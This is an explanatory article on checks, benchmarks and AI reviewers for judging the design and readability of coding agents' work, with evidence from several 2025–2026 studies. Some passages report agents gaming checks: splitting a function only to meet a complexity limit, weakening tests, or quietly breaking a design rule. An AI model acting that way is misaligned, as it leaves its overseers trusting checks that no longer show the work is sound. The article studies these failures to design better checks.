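A simple check could have caught many of the faults in agents' work, such as the `distinct()` patch in Django and the missing index check in the SQLite rewrite, but nobody had written one. Once written, a check covers all later patches with little extra work, whereas a reviewer has to look for the same faults again in every patch.

Custom checks used to be hard to justify because a programmer might spend a day writing a rule to catch a mistake that colleagues made twice a year. They are easier to justify with agents, which produce far more changes and can write the checks themselves.

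Checks may also work better than instructions. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer* cites an experiment called CodeSpec, in which models wrote code for complex tasks. The results passed 43.8% of the time with a textual description of the architecture and 71.8% of the time with executable checks that gave feedback during the work. If that holds generally, many of the design faults that reviewers find in agents' work should be turned into checks.

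### Rules, limits and budgets

A dependency rule states which parts of a program may use which others. ArchUnit, a testing tool for the language Java, lets programmers write such rules as tests. If the shop's program were in Java, the rule that only the subscriber code may open files could look like this:

```java
noClasses().that().resideOutsideOfPackage("..subscribers..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("java.nio.file..");
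```

Java code is organized into classes, and a package is a named group of classes. The test fails if any class outside the shop's `subscribers` package uses `java.nio.file`, a package that contains tools for reading files. If an agent added an unsubscribe page that opened `subscribers.txt` directly, the test would fail and name the class responsible.

The rule only approximates what the shop wants. It would also reject code that reads a harmless file, such as a newsletter template, and miss code that opens the subscriber list with Java's older `java.io` tools. Tools that check dependencies often miss some. In a comparison cited by Ghimire and Damian, ten such tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code.

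Architects call a check like this a fitness function. The term comes from evolutionary computing, where a fitness function scores how well each candidate solution performs. An architectural fitness function checks whether a system still has a property its designers want, and the team runs it regularly as the code changes. It can also test properties unrelated to dependencies, such as whether the program keeps working when one of its servers stops.

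Complexity limits reject any function whose cyclomatic or cognitive complexity exceeds a set number, often 10 or 15. Old codebases usually contain functions far above any sensible limit, so a team may apply the limit only to functions that a change modifies.

A performance budget limits the time, memory or number of database queries a task may use. The one-minute limit for cleaning a million addresses would be an example. A budget as loose as the time limits in Rsbuild and Cal.com would catch very little.

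### How a team at OpenAI enforced its design

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied heavily on such checks. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, started with an empty codebase in August 2025 and did not allow hand-written code. Five months later, OpenAI's Codex agents had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, and the project had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to.

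The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. Functions that every area needs, such as login, had to come in through a single interface. Custom linters (static analyzers that flag unwanted patterns) and tests of the code's structure rejected code that broke these rules. Other linters limited file size and enforced naming rules for data types. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages included instructions for fixing the problem.

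Long instructions worked less well. The team began with one big instruction file, which left the agent less room for the task and soon filled with outdated rules. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. When a rule in those documents wasn't enough, the team turned it into a check.

The code still got worse in ways the checks didn't prevent. Codex copied patterns it found in the codebase, including poor ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down principles, such as using shared helper code instead of writing new versions. Agents now regularly look for code that breaks these principles and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

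*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on software writer Martin Fowler's website, notes that the team's methods mix fixed checks with language models. The team's account is therefore not evidence that fixed rules alone were enough.

It is also a company's account of its own work, and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but doesn't explain how the team arrived at this figure. He reports no fault rates and no comparison with a similar team that had no custom linters. He warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment, and that the team doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

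### Review comments as hidden tests

The SWE-Gate benchmark gives more systematic evidence about constraints that come from code review. It has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, built around demands from real reviews, such as how a function should report an error. Each task has a planted bug and two hidden sets of tests. The functional tests check whether the agent fixed the bug, and the constraint tests check whether the fix also meets the reviewer's demand. Because tests check the constraints, SWE-Gate doesn't need a language model's verdict, which Yu and colleagues relied on for the design constraints in SWE-Shield.

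Four models tried every task twice, once with only the bug report and once with the constraint in plain words as well:

| Model | Fixed the bug, constraint not given | Fixed the bug, constraint given | Fixed it and met the constraint, not given | Fixed it and met the constraint, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
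| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

When the agents were told the constraint, 644 of their patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34%) broke the constraint. The percentages in the table imply that about half of the working patches broke it when the agents weren't told. So telling an agent what the reviewer wants helps, but a project that relied on this alone would still get many patches that break the constraint. Agents would probably do better if they could run the constraint tests, but SWE-Gate kept those tests hidden, so it doesn't measure this.

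All four models fixed fewer bugs when they also had to satisfy a constraint. GPT-5.5's drop is only about two tasks, and some of the larger drops may be partly chance because each model made one attempt per condition. Still, it is plausible that the constraints made the models less likely to fix the bugs. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which extra structural requirements lowered the share of tests that agents passed by 27 points on average.

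The 34% applies only to requirements that could be written as tests. SWE-Gate acknowledges that some review requirements don't yet fit this form. It also excludes candidate tasks whose constraint prescribed one particular implementation or whose tests required something the description didn't mention. This screening avoids the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected correct work.

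The remaining tasks mostly concern behaviour. About half involve error handling, and nearly half involve data types or formats, with some overlap. None of the benchmark's ten categories covers names, comments or general clarity. SWE-Gate is good evidence that many unwritten checks are possible, but its failure rate may be quite different from the rate for the demands it had to leave out.

### How much of a review survives the conversion

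*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports how many comments dropped out at each stage of a similar conversion. The process began with human comments on 671 pull requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked out the comments that raised a specific, verifiable problem, then tried to write a test for each. A test counted only if it failed on the code the reviewer had seen and passed on the corrected code.

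| Stage | Comments left | Share of the original comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human review comments | 1,313 | 100% |
| Specific and verifiable | 595 | 45% |
| Converted into a working test | 481 | 37% |
| A coding agent could use the comment to pass the test | 234 | 18% |

The last stage measures the agent's ability as well as the comment's clarity, so 37% is the better estimate of how much review can be turned into tests.

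The 481 tests cover 37% of the 1,313 review comments, but this share could be too low because many review comments are questions, thanks or praise and don't ask for any change. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 718 comments removed by the filter asked for no change and how many were real complaints that no test could capture. If 400 asked for no change, the 481 tests would cover 53% of the remaining 913 comments.

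But many of the tests check less than the reviewer meant. Of the 234 in the final set, only 42 run the code and check what it does. One of these comes from a library for building Telegram bots, where a reviewer noticed that a function would crash on a malformed keyboard layout. The test calls the function with such a layout and checks that it returns "false".

The other 192 tests inspect the source code, for example to check whether a certain name appears in it. In the analytics program PostHog, a reviewer objected to a field that could hold only 200 characters and suggested `TextField`, a type of field with no such limit. The test checks for `TextField` in the code. It would reject a different solution that also removed the limit, much as the pylint test rejected any function not called `get_annotation`. Zhang and colleagues found that some tests in their sample fitted one implementation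 too closely.

If the 481 working tests had the same share of behaviour tests as the final 234, only about 86 of the original comments, or 7%, would have produced one. The true figure could be higher, since the last stage may have removed a larger share of the behaviour tests than of the other kind.

GPT-5.2 also had the reviewer's comment and the corrected code when it wrote each test. Such a test can stop the same fault from coming back, but a person had to find the fault first.

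### Does the form of the guidance matter?

When a team has no check, it can still describe the design to the agent. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer* tested whether the form of that description matters, using six models and a small service for managing tasks. The design divided the service into seven parts. Those that handled users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications had to exchange messages through a shared channel instead of calling one another directly.

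Each model received the same design in five forms, ranging from ordinary prose and diagrams to code-like definitions with ArchUnit-style rules. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 90 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10.

Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the best and worst forms differed by only 0.17 points, less than the variation between runs with the same form. The difference was 0.92 for GPT-5 and between 0.83 and 2.42 for the four weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built only 33% of the operations in the design when given prose, but all of them when given the code-like definitions.

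No form of description was best for every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst average with the code-like definitions. With three runs per combination, some of these differences are probably due to chance. For a strong model, having a description seems to matter much more than its form, because Sonnet's average was more than three points lower without one.

### When the instructions don't match the code

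Guidance can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session with the code of 3,346 open-source projects. The files contained 41,090 statements that a certain file or folder exists, and the researchers estimate that only about 2.2% were wrong.

The dependency rules were less reliable. The researchers could check 184 of them, and the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written. The true share is probably higher, because in a sample of 40 rules that the checking program passed, it had missed violations of five. One file tells agents not to use Go's `encoding/json` library in business code, although the project already used it there in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

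These teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. That is reasonable during a gradual move away from an old library, but they rarely wrote in the files that the rule was a goal. The agent then has one instruction to avoid the library and 107 examples of using it. Nobody has tested which it follows, though Codex's habit of copying existing patterns at OpenAI suggests that an agent can follow the examples over the instruction.

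Running the check on the day it was written would have revealed the conflict. The team could then have listed the existing violations as exceptions and rejected only new ones. The timing of the check also seems to matter. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the reported violations after four months. In another project, the check ran automatically in continuous integration, and developers fixed the violations before each release.

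Many rules are too vague to check automatically. The researchers found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule but could check only 176 of them, partly because some referred to parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. Dependency rules are among the easiest design rules to automate, so the share that can be checked is probably lower for advice about clear names or sensible abstractions.

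### What a passing rule leaves open

A dependency rule can show that code respects a boundary but not whether the boundary is in the right place. In the task-management experiment, a new comment on a task had to trigger a notification to the task's assignee. The comment service didn't have the assignee's name, and the design didn't allow it to get the name from the task service. Some agents had the part that receives web requests pass the name along, while others quietly broke the rule. A patch that obeys the rule doesn't show whether tasks and comments should be separate services, which a designer might reasonably question.

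Rules also go out of date, sometimes without failing. If the shop moves its subscribers to a database, the ArchUnit rule will still pass, because the newsletter code no longer reads files. But an agent can now write database queries anywhere in the program, which is the same mistake the rule was meant to prevent. Someone has to notice this and write a new rule. In the projects Ghimire and Damian studied, about 1% of the statements about files and folders went out of date each month. Developers had fixed 61% of these by the end of the study, usually in the same change that moved the code.

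Agents can also satisfy a limit without achieving what it was for. The pairwise version of `clean_list` has a cognitive complexity of 8. If the shop set a limit of 5, an agent could meet it by moving the inner loop into a function of its own:

```python
def part_two(e, i):
    f = 0
    for j in range(i):
        if e[j].lower() == e[i].lower():
            f = 1
    return f

def clean_list(e):
    r = []
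    for i in range(len(e)):
        if part_two(e, i) == 0:
            r.append(e[i])
    return r
```

Each function now scores 3, so both pass. The program is as slow as before, and making it ignore stray spaces still takes two edits. A reader also has to look in two places to find out what it does.

Renaming `part_two` to `appeared_earlier` would make the split a real improvement, because a reader could then follow `clean_list` without looking at the other function. The complexity score would be the same with either name. Teams that give agents a number to meet can expect many splits like the one with `part_two`, as in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues. A second rule could ban such names, but an agent could satisfy it with a longer name that was just as unhelpful. Someone would still have to read the two functions to judge whether the split had made the program clearer.

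## Can AI reviewers judge what rules and tests miss?

An AI reviewer can tell a helpful name such as `appeared_earlier` from a useless one such as `part_two`, which a complexity limit cannot do. AI reviewers agree with people fairly well when someone has written down what to look for. They are much less reliable at finding hidden faults, ranking ordinary code by readability, or recognising choices a team made on purpose. In an experiment from November 2026, even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the faulty patches it read.

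### How an AI reviewer reaches a verdict

The reviewer receives the change, some context such as the original request and the surrounding code, and often a list of criteria. It returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, with comments explaining why. Some reviewers only read what they are given, while others can open any file in the project and run commands, including tests they write themselves.

For the mailing-list program, one criterion might be that a reader can follow `clean_list` without looking at any other function. Someone would have to translate that into terms of names, lengths or nesting before a fixed rule could check it, but an AI reviewer can apply it as written.

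An AI reviewer's verdict may be wrong, or may change if the same model reviews the same code again. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found variation in 9% to 15% of runs when models judged readability. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) repeated 20 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 and found no changed verdicts, but with only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

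### How closely do the verdicts match people's?

Researchers usually validate an AI reviewer by having people judge a sample of the same work. For SWE-Shield's panel of three models, Yu and colleagues report that at least two models chose the same label (satisfied, broken or not applicable) about 95% of the time. Three models choosing at random among those labels would produce a majority 78% of the time, so the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

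The comparison with people is more informative. Two experienced developers assessed the models' verdicts on 318 patches, and 80.8% matched their own. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two figures are inconsistent. With three labels, chance should produce agreement in at least a third of cases, so kappa should be at most about (0.808 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.71. The developers also seem to have seen the models' verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

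An error rate of 19% matters, but it doesn't overturn SWE-Shield's main result. Even if every mismatch were a patch that the models had wrongly flagged as breaking a constraint, the violation rate would still be 17–24%, down from 36–43%.

Other teams have made similar comparisons. *ProjDevBench* (2026) had a model check whether code broke explicit requirements. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a model use written criteria to judge whether patches were valid. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) had a model count the problems in each of 18 areas of code quality. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had models judge review comments instead of code.

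| Study | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ProjDevBench* | Whether code broke an explicit requirement | 85%, kappa 0.71 |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether a patch respected a design constraint (318 patches) | 81% |
| *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* | Whether a patch was valid (115 patches) | 78% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Whether a comment found a known defect or was otherwise useful (60 reviews) | 72% |
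| *When Single Agent Is Enough* | Number of problems in each area of quality (100 patches) | Correlations from 0.40 to 0.68 |

The studies used different code and measures, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the models seem to do best when asked a specific question.

Experts also disagreed with each other in the study by Pereira and colleagues, where agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Comparing the model's 72% with that range favours the model, because its verdict was measured against the majority of three experts, which is less erratic than a single expert's verdict.

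The model made most of its false-positive errors on patches that the human raters also found hard to judge. The raters were unanimous on 81 of the 115 patches and had to discuss the other 34. Of the model's 22 false-positive errors, 14 were on patches the raters had to discuss and eight were on patches where they were unanimous. These errors affected 41% of the discussed patches and 10% of the others.

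Opinions about readability are especially unstable. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers who rated reorganised code had only fair to moderate agreement. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) found developers' readability judgments inconsistent in 32% of cases in one dataset and 23% in another. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. Because such judgments vary so much, no reviewer can match them closely.

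### Obvious damage and subtle difficulty

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) compared readability scores from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with human ratings of 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets. The correlation averaged 0.54, compared with 0.53 for an older model by Posnett that relies on features a computer can count. GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation was 0.76 on a set of 17 programs but only 0.21 on the snippets that Buse and Weimer's students had rated.

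The AI judge did much better on code that the researchers had deliberately damaged. They took 200 classes from well-known projects and applied 13 kinds of damage, such as shortening names, removing comments and inserting branches that never run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the damaged version lower than the original 95.5% of the time in Java and 92.7% in Python.

One of the snippets the students rated shows why ordinary code is harder to judge. Its three statements open a menu in a television guide, and its average rating was in the bottom sixth of the dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out a one-letter name, unexplained numbers and true-or-false values, and a long final line, but it still gave the snippet 18 out of 20 because it underestimated how much these problems mattered to readers.

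Judging readability by counting features of the code can fail more badly. Wang and Barr describe a compact program that calculates the day of the week using a table of numbers hidden in text. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest score, while four established readability models ranked it as more readable than roughly three-quarters or more of the code. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another language model, identified it as hard to read.

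Wang and Barr got better results by using language models only to take measurements, such as how predictable each name is from the code before it. They put 11 measurements into a simple formula, which reached an average correlation of 0.63. They chose those measurements using the same six datasets, so the formula may do worse on new code.

### Can the reviewer find a fault nobody has pointed out?

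Shen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers could catch patches that pass SWE-bench's tests but are still wrong. They used 90 patches that agents wrote for Django. A stronger set of tests, followed by a check of every label, classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the project and run their own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

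| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

The reviewers did better at higher effort and raised few false alarms. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six incoming Django patches is wrong, which means 83% are correct without any reviewer. At that rate, 91% of the patches Opus accepted at high effort would be correct. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents a patch, but a project that relied on it would still find that about 9% of the patches it merged were faulty.

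These numbers may understate how well the reviewers judge patches. The stronger tests come from the official fix, so they can check for behaviour the issue never mentions. A model examined the 55 wrong patches and concluded that the issue required the tested behaviour in six cases and did not in 32. Most of the other 17 were unclear. Some of the "wrong" patches may therefore be reasonable answers to a vague request. The reviewers accepted fewer wrong patches when the issue stated the requirement.

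Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes agent software that puts every change through an AI reviewer. This gives them a commercial interest in AI review, but their results do little to promote it.

Pereira and colleagues traced each of 174 known defects from SWE-bench Verified to the pull request that seemed to have introduced it, then asked AI reviewers to review that pull request. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Having a model criticise and revise its own review raised the detection rate by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge.

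The test didn't compare AI reviewers with human ones, but the projects had merged these pull requests, so human reviewers had presumably missed the defects too. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them could usefully supplement human review but not replace it. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, so current AI reviewers may find more.

### What developers do with AI comments

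The largest independent field study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers had marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's.

Developers can mark a comment "resolved" just to dismiss it, and they sometimes act on a comment without marking it resolved. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. An earlier study they cite, by Goldman and colleagues, found that 60–70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, so the share left unresolved varies a lot with the tool and setting.

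The tools also comment on different things, so a team choosing an AI reviewer needs to know what it looks for. Among Copilot's resolved comments, 22% suggested another approach, 20% concerned documentation and 18% reported functional defects. For Cursor and Codex, about 88% concerned functional defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research on other review tools, whose comments on agents' pull requests were mostly about style.

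In 67 of the 470 discussions (14%), the AI comment was wrong. This doesn't give a false-alarm rate for all AI comments, because developers had replied to only about 7% of the unresolved ones. They may have ignored thousands of other mistaken comments.

An AI reviewer can also write useful comments without catching serious faults. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, as useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects. A team that measured only whether developers liked the comments could greatly overestimate how many defects the reviewer catches.

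### Criteria written for one task

A reviewer given general criteria such as "the code is well organised" must decide what they mean for a particular change. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore the project and then write criteria for the specific task. These cover where and how much the patch edits, whether it meets the request, whether it cheats (for instance, by weakening a test), and whether it can be expected to run properly.

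Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3. A second model reads the patch and sets sᵢ to 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

For the mailing list, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Lookup version | Pairwise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores differences in capital letters | 3 | 1 | 1 |
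| Keeps the first spelling | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Defines "the same address" in only one place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The last criterion distinguishes two versions that no test of their results could tell apart. But both versions would pass Raghavendra and colleagues' 0.7 threshold, so a team would have to decide which criteria a patch must meet.

To test the method, the researchers generated 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and picked the one with the highest score. When the stronger of two models wrote the patches, the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests on 54.2% of issues. Picking at random gave 39.6%, and picking with AI-written tests gave 49.0%. Picking a passing patch whenever one existed would have given 65.6%.

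That result shows that the criteria predict well which patches will pass the tests, but not whether they catch what the tests miss. To test this, the researchers looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, from a sample of 100 issues. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they demanded one particular fix.

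GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly checking its own work. Many of the useful criteria concerned behaviour that someone could have written a test for, so the method may be most valuable for finding missing tests. Official human fixes also sometimes lost marks under the criteria for editing the "wrong" place. OpenAI found a similar problem with tests that required a particular function name.

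### Does a second model know anything the first didn't?

An AI reviewer usually knows no more than the agent about what the owner or the team left unsaid. Among the unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues studied, developers most often rejected a comment because they had deliberately made the choice it questioned. This was the reason in 112 of the 470 discussions, and in 64 of those, the code reflected something about the project that the reviewer couldn't see.

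Giving the reviewer access to the project's history should help, though the history won't include preferences that nobody has expressed. A reviewer that had read the comments on Django's duplicate-options ticket could have warned against `distinct()`. Similarly, the models in SWE-Shield check patches against constraints taken from old reviews.

Models may also share blind spots, so nine reviews of one patch can tell you little more than one review would. Shen and colleagues mistakenly left three patches out of their main sample and later had all three Claude models review them at every effort setting. All 27 reviews, nine per patch, accepted the patch, although two of the three patches were wrong.

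Training on the same public projects may be one cause. When Opus 5.5 seemed to rely on its memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. But those patches may have been harder to judge, and another copy of Opus decided which reviews had relied on memory.

Using models from different companies is a sensible response, but the benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches, both will accept about 20% if their mistakes are independent, and 45% if their mistakes are the same. Shen and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Yu and colleagues didn't report whether three models did better than one.

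There is less direct evidence that AI reviewers favour long or polished code. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models judging written answers preferred longer answers and their own. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, patches that passed the tests still lost points for unnecessary edits, so suitable criteria can work against a preference for length, though it is unknown whether they remove it.

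A persuasive explanation from the agent that wrote the code could also mislead a reviewer. Raghavendra and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's reasoning can sway the model checking its work, so their judge saw only the request, the criteria and the finished patch. Starting the reviewer in a separate session similarly prevents it from adopting the coding agent's argument, but a reviewer based on the same model could still make the same mistake independently.

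Running experiments gives the reviewer evidence that neither model had at the start. But the reviewers in the Django experiment were allowed to do this and typically ran only one or two tests per patch. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using its thinking step, and six of those patches were wrong. A team may need to require particular experiments instead of leaving the choice to the reviewer. SWE-Gate went further and relied on executable tests because AI judges can be subjective and biased.

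### Where AI review works best and worst

AI review seems to work best on explicit requirements and written design constraints, followed by obvious readability problems. Its value for maintainability is less certain, because these studies compare models with people's opinions rather than with how much effort later changes took. A model that matched the experts perfectly would repeat any mistakes they made about which code will be hard to change.

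AI reviewers' ability to judge performance is largely untested. Shen and colleagues, for example, told their reviewers not to reject patches for being slow. A reviewer could probably spot the nested loops in the pairwise version, but timing the function on a list of realistic length would be better evidence than the reviewer's opinion.

The hardest thing for an AI reviewer to judge is whether code matches its owner's unstated intent. The reviewer can notice that `clean_list` keeps the oldest spelling of an address and ask whether the shop's owner wants that, but only the owner can answer.

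## How much of the value and risk of a long task lies in these qualities?

No study has directly measured how much of a long task's value or risk depends on qualities that automated checks miss. To do that, researchers would have to build the same product several times, some with careful design and some without, and then pay for years of changes to each one. The existing evidence comes from two very large agent projects and from records of ordinary software development. It suggests that the share is small when code is short-lived or copies an existing program. For a new product that people keep changing for years, the share could be large enough to decide whether the work was worth delegating.

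### What a delegated task is worth

A simple account of the value has four terms:

value = labour saved − review − repair − added cost of later changes

Poor maintainability and architecture mostly add work to later changes. Poor readability does too, and it also slows review. Teams usually repair slow code once the data has grown, and code that misses the owner's intent once the owner has seen the result. When the agent finishes, a team can see how much labour it saved but can only guess how much work later changes will take.

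As an illustration, suppose a project needs 50 successive changes. The first costs one unit of work, and each change makes the next one 2% more expensive. The 50th then costs 1.02⁴⁹, or about 2.6 units. The total is (1.02⁵⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.02, which is about 85 units instead of 50. Other rates and lifetimes give very different totals:

| Rise in cost per change | Total for 10 changes | Total for 50 changes | Total for 100 changes |
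|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 10.2 | 57 | 129 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 2% | 10.9 | 85 | 312 |
| 5% | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 |

Even a 5% rise with each change adds only about a quarter to the total over ten changes, but a 1% rise adds 70% over 100 changes. The largest number in the table is unrealistic, because any team would clean up the code or abandon it long before reaching that point.

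Now suppose agents at first make each change for half of what a person would cost, and that costs would have stayed flat if people had done the work. If the agents' cost rises 2% with each change, their total after 50 changes is 42 units, compared with 50 for people. But from the 37th change on, each new change costs more than it would have with a person, and by the 65th the agents' total is higher too. A team that watched only the total would notice the problem nearly 30 changes late.

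Human projects also get harder to change over time, and nobody knows how much using agents adds to that rise. SlopCodeBench's costs rose to 2.2 times their starting level over five or six checkpoints on average, or nearly 20% per checkpoint. Part of that may come from harder requirements, and each checkpoint is a large step. The developers in *Echoes of AI* were not significantly slower on AI-assisted code, which is compatible with agents adding nothing to the rise.

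### Two projects that had something to match

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026, without internet access. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

A few months later, a single engineer used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. The engineer, Sumner, created Bun and describes the translation in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Both accounts therefore come from people with an interest in the models looking good, though both list faults.

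| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| What the result had to match | The C language, existing test suites and GCC, an established compiler | The old version of Bun and its test suite |
| Who designed the structure | Mostly the agents | People, years earlier |
| Size | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of running the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
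| Test results | 99% on most compiler test suites | 100% on every supported platform |

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that the checks have to be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he used GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in that selection, and the script could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug.

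Even so, the compiler had serious shortcomings:

- The programs it produces are less efficient with all its optimisations on than GCC's are with all of them off.
- It can't produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it hands that stage to GCC.
- Carlini calls the quality of its code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.
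- New features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations and only partly succeeded.

We would expect the last problem in a poorly structured program, and it occurred even though Carlini had assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design. But he thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. A weak model would break old features in a well-structured compiler too, so we can't tell from his account how much of the trouble came from the structure.

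The Bun port went better, and it had much more to guide it. Agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig nearly line by line and kept the old architecture. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions without changes. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

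The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent set a block size to 64 instead of 2,048 as a temporary measure, and nobody changed it back. That cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Over a million comparisons did not reveal this typical performance cliff because none used a large enough project.

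Nineteen regressions is few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Prisma tested the port against memory leaks the company had run into, and reported that the port handled them perfectly. Willison confirmed in July that Anthropic's coding tool was running on it. The team thinks the new code is as easy to work with as the old. This is plausible, since the two look so alike, but the port was less than two months old when Sumner published that view.

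Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, but adds that they would never have done it. The port's value is therefore what a more stable Bun is worth to its users, rather than a year's wages for three engineers.

Most new products have no existing program, like GCC or the old Bun, that developers can run to find out what the new one should do. Someone also has to choose the architecture, which the Bun team already had. The projects that used GCC and the old Bun this way are good evidence that agents can do enormous amounts of work towards a goal that is already specified, but much weaker evidence about how agents handle goals that are still vague. Having a program to copy isn't enough either. The SQLite rewrite passed its own tests but ran thousands of times too slowly.

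### What happened when companies and developers used more AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
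| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly doubled, though the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself increased it by a factor of 1.46. They call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share that was not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. These results don't suggest a sudden collapse in quality.

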